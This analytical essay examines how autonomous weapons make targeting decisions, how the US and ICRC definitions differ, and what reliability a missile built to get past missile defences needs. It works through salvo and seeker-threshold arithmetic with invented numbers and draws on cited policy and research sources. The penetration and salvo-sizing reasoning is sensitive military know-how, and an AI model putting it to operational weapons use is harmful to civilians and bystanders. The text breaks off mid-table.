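# Autonomous weapons that make targeting decisions, and the reliability demanded of weapons built to get past missile defences

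## When a weapon makes the targeting decision

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. An early example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but governments, lawyers and campaigners still disagree about which weapons the term covers. This matters because a rule binds only the weapons that meet its definition.

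Autonomous targeting is a pressing issue for missiles built to get past missile defences, because such a missile may be out of contact with the people who launched it, short of time, and facing a defender who hides what the defence can do. How reliable the missile would need to be depends first on what it decides. Most of what a guided missile does in flight involves no decision about whom or what to attack.

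Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machines never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law; they execute processes. A weapon "chooses" its target only in the sense that a process inside it, rather than a person, determined which object it would strike.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps. The first two are search, in which a sensor sweeps an area, and detection, in which it picks up something that stands out from the background. Identification is working out what the object is, for example a warship rather than a tanker. Selection is the decision to attack that particular object. Engagement is the use of force, when the gun fires or the missile steers to the object and strikes it. Assessment checks whether the strike worked. Armed forces divide the sequence in slightly different ways, and one common version is find,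 fix, track, target, engage, assess.

The targeting decision is the selection of a target. A missile makes that decision if it arrives over five ships and selects one to attack, even if its flight was otherwise simple. Following an aircraft that a pilot has picked out involves no targeting decision, although the missile makes many rapid corrections to stay behind it. A person can keep the choice of target while machines find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, and guide the weapon to the one the operator picks.

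Narrowing down targets starts long before a weapon is launched. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the process in NATO doctrine. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts find and describe candidates. Reviewers check the intelligence and assess whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the approved candidates, and the crew that carries out the strike must still confirm, by eye or by sensor, that it has found the listed target. When a target turns up too late for this process, staffs apply the same criteria faster and less formally. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only tasks near the end of the process for the foreseeable future, because a munition carries far less information and computing power than a headquarters.

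That history makes the word "select" ambiguous. Suppose an officer tells a weapon to look for enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. On an inclusive reading, the officer and the weapon selected the target together, while on a narrow reading only the weapon did, because only the weapon singled out that vehicle. Sari concludes that selection is never a fully automated function, even in a truly autonomous weapon, and that definitions should describe how the work divides between operator and machine. This is right as an account of the whole process, but somebody or something still has to choose the particular vehicle to attack, and that choice determines whether the weapon hits the right target.

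### Target profiles and the rules of war

To make that final selection, an autonomous weapon compares what it senses with a stored description called a target profile. The profile may be a radar signal, the heat of an engine or the image of a hull. According to Sari, people who work on these weapons widely assume that operators, rather than the weapon, define the profile in advance, and that the weapon then looks for things that fit it.

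A profile describes a type of object, so a match shows only that something resembles that type. Resemblance is nearly enough to identify an anti-ship missile, because very few other objects fly at a warship in the same way. It is less reliable for a lorry, since an army and a civilian business may use the same model. People are harder still to identify as targets. Lundgren and Wood observe that machines are generally better at recognising a platform, such as a vehicle or an aircraft, than at telling whether a person is a combatant.

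Three rules of war govern targeting decisions. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is a military objective.

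The rules apply in order because, as Sari points out, nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target before establishing what the target is. An operator who picks out one ship can take both steps before launch. If the operator instead launches a weapon to find a ship, they do not yet know which ship it will be or what will be next to it, and lawyers disagree about how much of the checking can be done before launch.

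### The American definitions and the Red Cross's

Much of the debate starts from three definitions in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's standing policy on the subject.

- An *autonomous* weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design allows operators to "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
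- A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The first version of the policy, in 2012, used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text drops "human", but the new text also defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't affect who must select targets.

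A weapon that can fire without human input, such as a gun that a sailor can only switch off, is autonomous even when a person supervises it. Under the Department's policy, an operator can select a target by choosing either an individual target or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. Choosing a type of target, such as a model of tank or a class of ship, does not count.

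The definitions also use different verbs, which allows them to overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to attack only targets a person has selected. A weapon that can select targets therefore meets both definitions if its users intend never to use that ability. Noah Tan gives an example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack. Tan describes the drones as potentially autonomous weapons that their users reportedly operate as semi-autonomous ones. If so, a change in operating procedure could move them from one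 class to the other.

In a 2026 paper quoted by Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage […] one or more targets without human intervention". The American definition is essentially the same. Lundgren and Wood treat the two as a single "standard view", which many states, scholars and campaign groups share.

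Taken literally, though, the two definitions differ in two ways. The Pentagon's depends on what a weapon can do and the ICRC's on what it does, so a drone with an autonomous mode that nobody switches on fits the Pentagon's definition more clearly. The second difference matters more for missiles, and here the ICRC's is the broader definition. If an operator picks a flotilla and the missile picks the ship, American policy treats the missile as semi-autonomous. The ICRC's definition makes no exception for groups of targets, so by its wording the missile has selected a target without human intervention.

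### Who chose the object struck

The person who lays a land mine chooses its location and fuse, but not who sets it off. The fuse triggers when something matches its target profile, which may be only a weight. Lundgren and Wood therefore list land mines among the weapons that meet the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. Mines would fall under the Pentagon's policy if it did not explicitly exclude them.

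A heat-seeking missile that locks on before launch is semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the target before firing. The pilot points the missile's seeker (the sensor and software that find and follow a target) at an enemy aircraft, receives a signal that it has locked on, and fires. If the seeker strays in flight and the missile hits a different aircraft, that is a grave wrong engagement, but the fault lies in carrying out the pilot's choice, not in the choice itself.

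A missile that locks on *after* launch is harder to classify. Its operator sends it towards a chosen target, but the seeker switches on only near the end of the flight, when it scans the area ahead and locks onto an object. The U.S. Department of Defense counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can find something to home on, are the ones the operator selected. The seeker still selects the object, but when the procedures work, that object is the operator's target.

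This rule is sensible but strange, because the missile's class depends on a probability and on how its crew uses it, even though nothing inside the missile changes. If the crew fires it over open sea minutes after a clear sighting, it carries out a human choice. If they fire it into a crowded strait on old information, the seeker may find several objects that fit its profile, none of which a person has picked out.

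Once its crew switches it on, Phalanx selects and fires at targets without input from an operator. It searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, and judges whether it has destroyed the target. Where the crew can also step in and stop it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It has drawn comparatively little objection, for reasons unrelated to its degree of autonomy. Its targets are missiles and military aircraft, which are military objectives by their nature, and Sari notes that such systems have mostly operated where there are few civilians. American policy exempts defensive uses of this sort from the special senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

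The Israeli Harpy makes the same kind of choice away from the ship. It is a loitering munition, a drone that stays over an area until it finds a target to dive into, and from the early 1990s it could detect enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. A person chose the area and the kind of signal, and the Harpy selected the radar to attack. Tan calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That seems too cautious in the ordinary case, because the Pentagon does not accept a general class such as "any radar of this kind" as a specific target group. The doubt is more reasonable when the operator already knows of a particular radar and sends the Harpy to destroy it.

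The last case is a drone that loses its radio link to jamming after its pilot has picked a target on a screen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could continue towards the selected target by themselves. They were still semi-autonomous after losing the link, because a person had chosen the target. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, were closer to being autonomous. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups by hand, but each drone could correct its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. Where a drone did so, a person chose the group but the drone may have chosen the individual aircraft. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, belongs in the autonomous class. Ukrainian intelligence described it that way, and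 reports say it can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator. All three weapons can keep flying under jamming, but their class depends on whether a person had picked the target before the link was lost.

### Autonomy without machine learning

An autonomous weapon needs a sensor, a target profile, and a mechanism that applies force when the sensor's readings match the profile. None of these has to involve machine learning. A mine's fuse can be purely mechanical. Phalanx went to sea in 1980 and the Harpy flew in the early 1990s, long before machine learning could recognise objects well enough for targeting.

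Some authors reserve the term for more sophisticated systems. The British Ministry of Defence formerly required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition this narrow serves a political purpose and differs from general usage. Their objection is fair, because the definition excludes the Harpy, a weapon that picks its own targets.

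Machine learning changes what a profile can be. An engineer can describe the signal of a known radar precisely enough for anyone with the right training to say what would match it, but nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light, half under a net. Training a recogniser avoids the need for a written description by adjusting a large number of internal values until the recogniser sorts example images correctly. Those values together form the profile, and no one can tell from reading them what else would match. Sari expects the new methods to bring autonomous targeting to a wider set of targets in a wider range of places. The gain is hard to separate from the hazard, because the weapons would be used where resemblance is a less reliable guide, with profiles that people are less able to inspect.

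A recogniser can be trained before the weapon enters service and then kept fixed, so that the weapon used is the same as the one tested. If it keeps learning during use, it doesn't stay the same for long enough to test. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that learns in the field would almost certainly be unlawful, so they refuse to make such learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Doing so would condemn every autonomous weapon in advance for a feature that most of them lack.

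### Proposals of 2026 for better definitions

On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its policy within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order prompted a round of proposals.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the linked sensors, software and weapons that take an attack from first sighting to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. This wider definition has some merit. Software such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which picks out objects in video and satellite images, applies no force, so Sari classes it as decision support, with at least one human decision between its output and any strike. But Sari also accepts that automation can reduce the operator's part to confirming what the machine proposes. Under a definition that covers only the munition, such a strike would still count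 as a human choice. The drawback of the wider definition is that the missile and the software that first flagged its target become one weapon, which makes it harder to say where in the chain the choice was made.

Lundgren and Wood, in a draft of November 2026, propose replacing the single definition of an autonomous weapon with a base definition and optional modules. They object that the standard definition's wording covers war dogs and even soldiers. It also assumes a working weapon, so a strict reading would leave a broken one unregulated. And it is so broad that a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda might qualify. Their base definition covers machine-based weapons that "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input" when they are working properly and someone has activated them. Drafters then add the modules their purpose requires,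 which cover the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether the weapon is for use against people or objects, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it moves or operates in a swarm.

The scheme sorts weapons well. Phalanx and the Harpy share the base definition and the target class, but the movement module separates them, because Phalanx is bolted to the ship it defends and the Harpy roams over someone else's territory. The scheme helps less with hard cases. It leaves each drafter to supply the scale of autonomy and does not define "select", so it does not clarify how to classify a missile that locks on after launch.

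Tan's proposal is more modest and addresses the difficulty more directly. He wants the Pentagon to keep its categories, to say where newer uses of AI such as planning agents fall among them, and above all to say how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person selected that formation, but it no longer exists as a group, and the drones have only a profile of a tank and an area to search. Tan thinks that this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment. The same problem arises for any weapon whose target can move while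 the weapon is on its way, and it grows with the length of the flight.

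## What a missile must decide for itself to get past a defence

A missile defence makes a moving target harder to hit, because the defender tries to destroy the missile in flight and may jam the radio link used to correct its aim. Both threats give designers a reason to let the missile decide more for itself. Many of those decisions concern its own flight, though, so the person who launched it can still choose the target.

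### What a missile defence does

A missile defence is a network of sensors and interceptors linked by a command system. The United States has sensors on land, at sea and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* for legislators on American ballistic missile defence. Most modern American interceptors destroy a missile by colliding with it.

The network has to detect a launch, track the missile, distinguish the warhead from the objects around it, and intercept it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, describes how the Ground-based Midcourse Defense does this. It is the only system that now protects the continental United States from intercontinental missiles. Satellites and forward radars detect the launch within a minute. When its engines stop, the missile releases its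 warhead among other objects, such as the spent rocket stage and perhaps decoys. Long-range radars track these objects, and the system launches interceptors towards a predicted meeting point. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle", which uses its own infrared sensor to pick the object most like a warhead and steers into its path. The kill vehicle therefore makes its own targeting decision, although a mistake would let a warhead through rather than kill a bystander.

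The hardest step for the defence is telling the warhead from decoys. Light and heavy objects follow the same path in the near-vacuum of space, so a light decoy can stay alongside a warhead for the 20 to 30 minutes that a missile from North Korea would spend there. Air slows light decoys more than the warhead when they re-enter the atmosphere, but this last phase takes less than a minute, and interceptors built for it must be based close to what they protect.

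The panel found no existing system shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It considers shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads much easier to defend against. Golden Dome, the layered shield that the United States now plans, could cost $1.2 trillion over two decades and still fail to stop a major attack by a military peer, according to an official estimate of May 2026 reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

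### The broad ways past a defence

Hypersonic glide vehicles, among the newest weapons, ride up on a rocket and then glide through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. That speed cuts the time a defender has to act, but ordinary ballistic warheads are at least as fast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on these gliders, they differ from ballistic warheads because they can change course after leaving the rocket. The defender therefore cannot predict a glider's path and has trouble working out its target.

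Flying low also helps a missile get past defences. Gliders fly below the altitudes where long-range interceptors usually work, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*. Cruise missiles fly like small aircraft and stay close to the ground. The office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* describes American defences against high-flying warheads as ill-suited to stopping cruise missiles.

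Decoys exploit the defender's difficulty in telling objects apart, and they use up interceptors. Large attacks also use up interceptors, without relying on deception, but they don't guarantee success. Lieutenant General Collins of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress in 2026 that Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles on April 13, 2024. He lists that barrage among the attacks that the defenders defeated.

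Finally, an attacker can strike the defence itself. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* counts attacks on the defender's equipment as a countermeasure, alongside decoys and manoeuvring warheads. Radars are the obvious targets because long-range interception depends on a chain of them.

Few of the methods for getting past a defence require a missile to choose its own target. A missile can release decoys on a schedule and follow a low route that planners drew. A hundred missiles can arrive together because their crews fired them together. Only attacking radars gives a direct reason for autonomous targeting, mainly when the attacker doesn't know where the radars are.

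### Flying, responding to threats and choosing a target

Sending a missile to a defended target involves deciding how it flies, how it responds to threats and what it strikes (the targeting decision). Flying includes working out where it is, following a route and staying stable. Responding to a threat might mean turning away from an interceptor or navigating by other means when someone jams its satellite signal. People can make any of these three decisions before launch or leave it to the missile, and they can leave one to the missile without leaving it the others.

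| Weapon | How to fly | How to respond to a threat | What to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile aimed at coordinates | Follows a path computed before launch | Uses decoys or turns that planners prepared, if any | A person fixes the coordinates |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Steers through the atmosphere for most of the flight | Changes course, by plan or by onboard calculation | A person fixes the coordinates, unless the vehicle has a seeker for moving targets |
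| Anti-ship missile such as LRASM | Follows a planned route, then guides itself | Carries countermeasures against the ship's defences | A person may name the ship, but the missile has to find it |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Patrols an area | Can rely on a planned route | A person sets the area and type of signal, and the munition picks the radar |
| Group of drones | Each drone flies itself and keeps its place in the group | The others can make up for drones that the defence destroys | A person may list the targets or only name a group of them |

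A ballistic missile can fly from launch to impact without human help and never make a targeting decision. If it destroys the wrong building because somebody entered the wrong coordinates, the mistaken choice was human. The same is true of a much more sophisticated glider, provided that it flies to coordinates. Its software might plan the route, detect an interceptor and swerve without ever comparing an object with a target profile.

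A planned response works only against a defence that the planners foresaw. The American Physical Society panel points out that major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, and that designers hope they will remain effective for at least another decade, so planners have to guess what defences will look like 20 years ahead. A missile that can react in flight depends less on that guess. Such a missile may not need to be hypersonic. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that hypersonic missiles would probably survive no better than ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads, unless they met highly effective long-range defences, which no potential adversary of the United States had deployed at the time.

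The anti-radar Harpy's flight is slow and fairly simple, but the weapon itself chooses which radar to hit. A loitering weapon doesn't have to make that choice. Israel's Delilah, a cruise missile that can also circle over an area, was designed so that an officer, usually in the aircraft that launched it, identifies the specific target through a data link, which is an attractive arrangement as long as the link works.

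A group of drones must also decide which drone attacks which target. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, expects in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that AI will let weapons share information about targets and coordinate their strikes after launch. This would help them overwhelm a defence and make up for losses. Suppose a person lists ten vehicles and sends ten drones, and the defender shoots down four. The remaining six must decide which vehicles on the list to attack, but a person has still picked every vehicle they hit. If the person names only a formation, each drone also selects its own vehicle. The American CBU-105, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, already worked this way. It scattered 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition could find and attack a vehicle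 by itself.

The three decisions can overlap. Evasion uses time and energy, so a missile that has swerved too often may no longer be able to reach its target. Its software then needs a rule for whether to give up or attack something else. If a group of missiles responds to a defending radar by attacking it, that response is also a targeting decision. A project to improve penetration (a missile's survival of the defence) could therefore introduce autonomous targeting without anyone intending it.

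### Finding a ship that has moved

Anti-ship missiles can't avoid the problem by flying to set coordinates, because the ship will have moved. Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a stealthy subsonic cruise missile, entered American service in 2018. A crew can direct it at a ship, update it over a data link, or leave it to find a target with sensors that detect radio and radar emissions and form infrared images. Its software is supposed to locate enemy ships and avoid neutral ones. In its first flight test, in 2013, it detected three ships and hit the one its testers had assigned.

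Published estimates give LRASM a range of 926 km and a top speed of 310 metres per second. At that speed, the longest flight takes

926,000 m ÷ 310 m/s ≈ 2,990 seconds, or about 50 minutes.

A ship doing 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, can move about 46 km in that time. If its direction is unknown, it may be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers about 6,700 square km.

The results of this simple model depend heavily on its inputs. Lockheed Martin has claimed only that the range exceeds 370 km. A flight of that length takes about 20 minutes and leaves an area of roughly 1,100 square km. A coastline or a known course would reduce the area further, but missiles often take indirect routes, which increase it, and the crew's information may already be old at launch. If the last sighting was 20 minutes old by then, the area for the longest flight nearly doubles, to about 13,000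 square km.

The US Navy faced the same difficulty in the 1980s with an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile. If the missile reached the target ship's expected position and found nothing, it used its radar to search the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it. Work classes it as an autonomous weapon, even though its crew fired it at a particular enemy ship. That seems right for the search, since the crew could not control which ship the radar found first.

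On arrival, the missile's software has to distinguish ships from everything else, warships from merchant ships, and the intended ship from other warships. How much of this it has to do depends on the order. If an officer chose a flotilla, the missile can pick any ship in it. If the officer chose one particular ship, a profile of its class isn't enough, because sister ships look much the same, and the missile might sink a warship that no person had picked. That ship could still be a lawful target, but it could also belong to a neutral country that bought ships of the same design.

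The software also needs a rule for when nothing matches its target. According to Work, Pentagon policy is that a weapon should break off or seek further input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement in the time its users intended. A missile that is out of contact can only break off. Choosing where on the hull to strike is not a targeting decision, because the ship has already been chosen by then.

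### What a fresh position is worth

A data link can shrink the search dramatically. If a ship moves at speed *v* and somebody last saw it a time *t* before the missile arrives, it lies within an area

A = π(*vt*)².

The search area grows with the square of the time since the target's position was last updated, so a late update reduces it far more than an early one. A position that is ten minutes old when the missile arrives leaves about 270 square km to search, and a five-minute-old position leaves about 67, a hundredth of the original 6,700.

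If other ships were scattered at random, one to every 1,000 square km, the original area would contain six or seven of them on average. (The density is invented, and real shipping bunches into lanes.) After the five-minute update, the chance of finding any other ship in the area would be only about one in fifteen. The missile would usually have just one candidate, the ship the crew meant.

The update helps less when ships travel together. An escort, or a merchant vessel in the same convoy, stays inside the smaller circle with the target, so the missile still has to tell them apart. The update also requires somebody to keep watching the target until late in the flight, and the missile must receive the message.

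A data link also has drawbacks, as the Pentagon found with LOCAAS, a small loitering munition meant to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search a box of 62 square miles, about 160 square km, and attack anything that matched its stored profiles. It tested well, but Work reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of wrong engagements too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. In his view, a data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the price and given an enemy something new to attack. The box was about a fortieth of the 6,700 square km in the LRASM example. The comparison is rough, because land is usually more crowded than open sea, but it shows how seriously officials took even a much smaller search.

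A faster missile also leaves the ship less time to move. The Congressional Budget Office describes hypersonic missiles as intended to strike from thousands of kilometres away in roughly 15 to 30 minutes. In 15 minutes, a ship at 30 knots can travel about 14 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere within some 600 square km. That area is still far too large for the missile to hit the ship without searching for it, and a fast missile's seeker has less time to examine what it finds.

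### Research on autonomy for hypersonic weapons

Some of the fullest public accounts of this research come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that has worked on hypersonic vehicles for more than 40 years. According to the laboratory's *Catch me if you can?*, its seven-year, $40 million Autonomy for Hypersonics campaign ended in 2024. Other agencies were to provide over $40 million more to continue the work.

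The campaign's original aims covered all three kinds of decision. In *Autonomous Hypersonics*, a 2018 article for Sandia, Lacy says that AI would shorten mission planning and "enable adaptive targeting decisions". Vehicles would adjust to unexpected flight conditions and to countermeasures that appeared in flight. They would also follow moving targets and switch to "newly designated" ones, for example after the leading vehicles had destroyed the primary targets. Lacy doesn't specify whether a person would designate the new targets over a link or the vehicle would do so itself, and only the second would be autonomous targeting.

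Sandia's roadmap is clearer about when the targeting decision moves on board. *Efforts to Integrate Autonomous and AI Capabilities into Hypersonic Systems* (Roesler, 2020) sets out five stages, starting with vehicles programmed in advance. At the second stage, vehicles get better at knowing their own position, and at the third they can work without GPS and accept new coordinates in flight, but people still choose where they go. The targeting decision first moves on board at the fourth stage, called "target hunting". People supply only approximate coordinates and a target's signature before launch, and a sensor on the vehicle identifies the target near the end of the flight. This is the LRASM problem at much higher speed. A vehicle at the last stage would combine data from outside sources, learn from the experience of other strike vehicles and adapt its flight plan. Most of what this stage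 adds concerns flight and response to threats, even though it sounds the most autonomous.

Calling a missile "autonomous" says little about how much it decides for itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *A4H Abstract* (2021) describes the hypersonic systems of its day as "already autonomous" but with little ability to perceive their surroundings and adapt. In 2018, Lacy wrote that such vehicles acted on their own but followed preprogrammed rules and relied on GPS to hit accurately. They were autonomous in roughly the same sense as the ballistic missile in the table.

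Sandia's published results are narrower than its aims, and most concern planning and flight. The 2021 abstract reports that software for planning missions and controlling vehicles had moved on to customer-funded test flights. *Autonomy for Hypersonics* (McEntire, 2021) reports a successful wind-tunnel test at hypersonic speed with the control system running. It also shows the steps by which an idea should reach a real vehicle, from simulation through slow aircraft to an experiment on a hypersonic rocket. Some of the work was at an early step, with student interns building two small drones to try out navigation and target-recognition software. Each drone passed a final flight test, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy New Mexico interns build drones to test hypersonic tech*. Drones with four or six rotors are useful for checking software, but flying them reveals little about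 how well it would recognise a target at a mile a second.

In his slides, McEntire claims "state-of-the-art accuracy" for neural networks in target recognition but gives no figure. The project also explored training the networks on synthetic data, and his comparison with commercial AI shows why. Commercial systems can draw on large sets of labelled images and often need only recognise a class of object, such as a car, while military systems lack training data, have to identify objects precisely and face an adversary who wants them to fail. These public accounts describe no flight in which a hypersonic vehicle picked out its own target, though classified work may have gone further.

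## What reliability means for a weapon that chooses its target

Reliability is the probability that a weapon does what its users require of it under stated conditions. An artillery shell only has to leave the gun, fly and explode. A weapon that chooses its own target must also strike the right object and avoid striking anything else, and a single probability cannot describe how well it does both.

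Reliability is different from accuracy, which is how close a weapon comes to its point of aim. A missile can land within a metre of that point every time even when it has chosen the wrong target, such as a ferry. Safety concerns the harm a weapon must not cause, including while it sits in storage or burns in a crashed aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on nuclear weapons, distinguishes safety, which is about how things fail, from reliability, which is about what has to work. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, for example in fog or after an enemy repaints a ship. Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what the weapon will do, so a missile known to have a flat battery is predictable but unreliable.

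Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that perhaps the greatest obstacle to using autonomous weapons is trusting them to do what they should, when they should. Hall is describing what troops need from a weapon, whereas people near the target need it not to act when it shouldn't.

### Missed and wrong engagements

A weapon that chooses its target can fail by not striking the target its users intended (a missed engagement) or by striking something they did not intend (a wrong engagement). A missile that finds nothing and falls into the sea has only missed, but one that flies past a warship and sinks a freighter has done both. The attacker suffers most of the consequences of a miss, while the freighter's crew suffers those of the wrong engagement.

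The Pentagon's closest term for a wrong engagement is "unintended engagement". Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the official definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike on the correct target can count if it harms too many people nearby.

Reducing one of the two failures makes the other more likely because of how a seeker identifies targets. In a simple version, its software scores each object on how well it fits the target profile, and the missile attacks only if the score passes a threshold. The scores of warships and freighters both vary with the weather and the angle of view, so some freighters will score higher than some views of the warship. Lowering the threshold makes the missile less likely to overlook the warship but more likely to attack a freighter.

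The table gives invented figures for a missile with one warship and 20 merchant ships in view.

| Threshold | Chance that the warship fails to match | Chance that any one merchant ship matches | Chance that at least one of the 20 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Middle | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| Loose | 2% | 5% | 64% |

The last column follows from the one before it. At the middle threshold, the seeker is right about 99 merchant ships in every 100, but it has to judge 20 of them as well as the one warship. The chance that no merchant ship matches is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one does. This treats the 20 errors as independent, although ships of the same design would tend to match together.

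The probability that a match is correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common real targets are among the things the seeker examines. Suppose there is only an even chance that the warship is still in the area. If it has left, every match is false. Over many such flights, the middle threshold would average 0.45 correct matches and 0.2 false ones per flight, so nearly a third of matches would be false.

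A missile that mistakes a merchant ship for the warship will not necessarily strike it. If the software compares all the ships in view and selects the one with the highest score, it will usually select the warship, provided the warship is there and the missile has time to examine every ship. Keeping the chance of any false match to 1% would require a seeker that mistakes no more than about one merchant ship in 2,000 for the warship. A recent report of the warship's position may be an easier way to reduce the risk, since it leaves fewer ships to examine.

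Time spent searching matters for the same reason. Scharre compares the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. If both carried the same seeker with the same flaw, the Harpy would be more likely to hit the wrong target because it would come across more objects. The rate of wrong engagements therefore depends on the mission as well as the seeker.

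### How many missiles to fire

A missile that has to get past a defence must complete several steps in turn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it launches properly with probability 0.95, flies properly with probability 0.90, survives the defence with probability 0.80 and chooses the right target with probability 0.90. Its chance of completing all four is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62.

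No step looks alarming by itself, yet the missile fails almost four times in ten. Attackers make up for this by firing several. If each missile succeeds with probability *p*, and no missile's result affects another's, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Three missiles give a 94% chance and four give 98%, so an attacker who wants at least 95% must fire four.

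If better defences cut the chance of penetration from 0.80 to 0.30, each missile succeeds 23% of the time, and the attacker needs 12 for a 95% chance of at least one success. Launching more missiles compensates for missed engagements, but it also raises the chance of a wrong one. If each missile launched has a 1% chance of a wrong engagement, the chance of at least one rises from 3.9% with four missiles to 11.4% with twelve.

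The rise to 11.4% assumes that the risk stays at 1% per missile launched, even though the better defence destroys more missiles before they can hit a freighter. If the defence stops missiles heading for the wrong ship as often as it stops the others, the rate per launch falls to about 0.4%, and twelve missiles carry a 4.4% risk, hardly more than four did before. The higher figure is more realistic if a missile that strays towards an undefended freighter also escapes the warship's defences, or if the improved defence includes jamming and decoys that make recognition harder. The example shows how better defences could endanger bystanders, but does not prove that they do.

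### Failures that missiles share

The salvo formula assumes that missiles fail independently, so one missile's failure does not change the next one's chances. This is reasonable for a fault like a badly fitted fin, but not for software, because a flaw in one missile is likely to be present in every identical copy. Scharre recalls that eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, all suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line.

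The result changes if the 0.90 for target choice applies to the whole salvo, so that the stored profile is right or wrong for all the missiles together. One time in ten it would be wrong, perhaps because the enemy has altered the ship. Each missile still succeeds 62% of the time, so tests of single missiles would show no difference. But four missiles now have an 89% chance of success instead of 98%, and no salvo, however large, can exceed 90%.

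Shared flaws also make wrong engagements more likely to happen together. If twelve missiles each have a 1% chance of error and err independently, a salvo that goes wrong will usually contain one wrong engagement. If a shared flaw accounts for the whole 1%, the chance that anything goes wrong is 1%, but all twelve missiles may go wrong together. The average number of wrong engagements is the same in both cases. Scharre is most concerned about shared flaws, because thousands of identical weapons might make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. The harm also depends on what each weapon can do before anyone stops it. A faulty Harpy can destroy one wrong radar, but a drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out.

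The weather, the defender, and the old sighting that sent all the missiles to the same place also link their chances of success. Some of these links help the attacker. For example, a salvo uses up interceptors, so its later missiles may get through more easily.

### Standards for nuclear weapons and mines

Numerical limits on weapon failures do exist. The table lists the main American criteria for nuclear weapons and the international limits for anti-personnel mines.

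| Weapon and situation | Failure | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon in normal conditions | Nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear weapon in an accident | Nuclear detonation before it receives its enabling signals | 1 in a million per accident |
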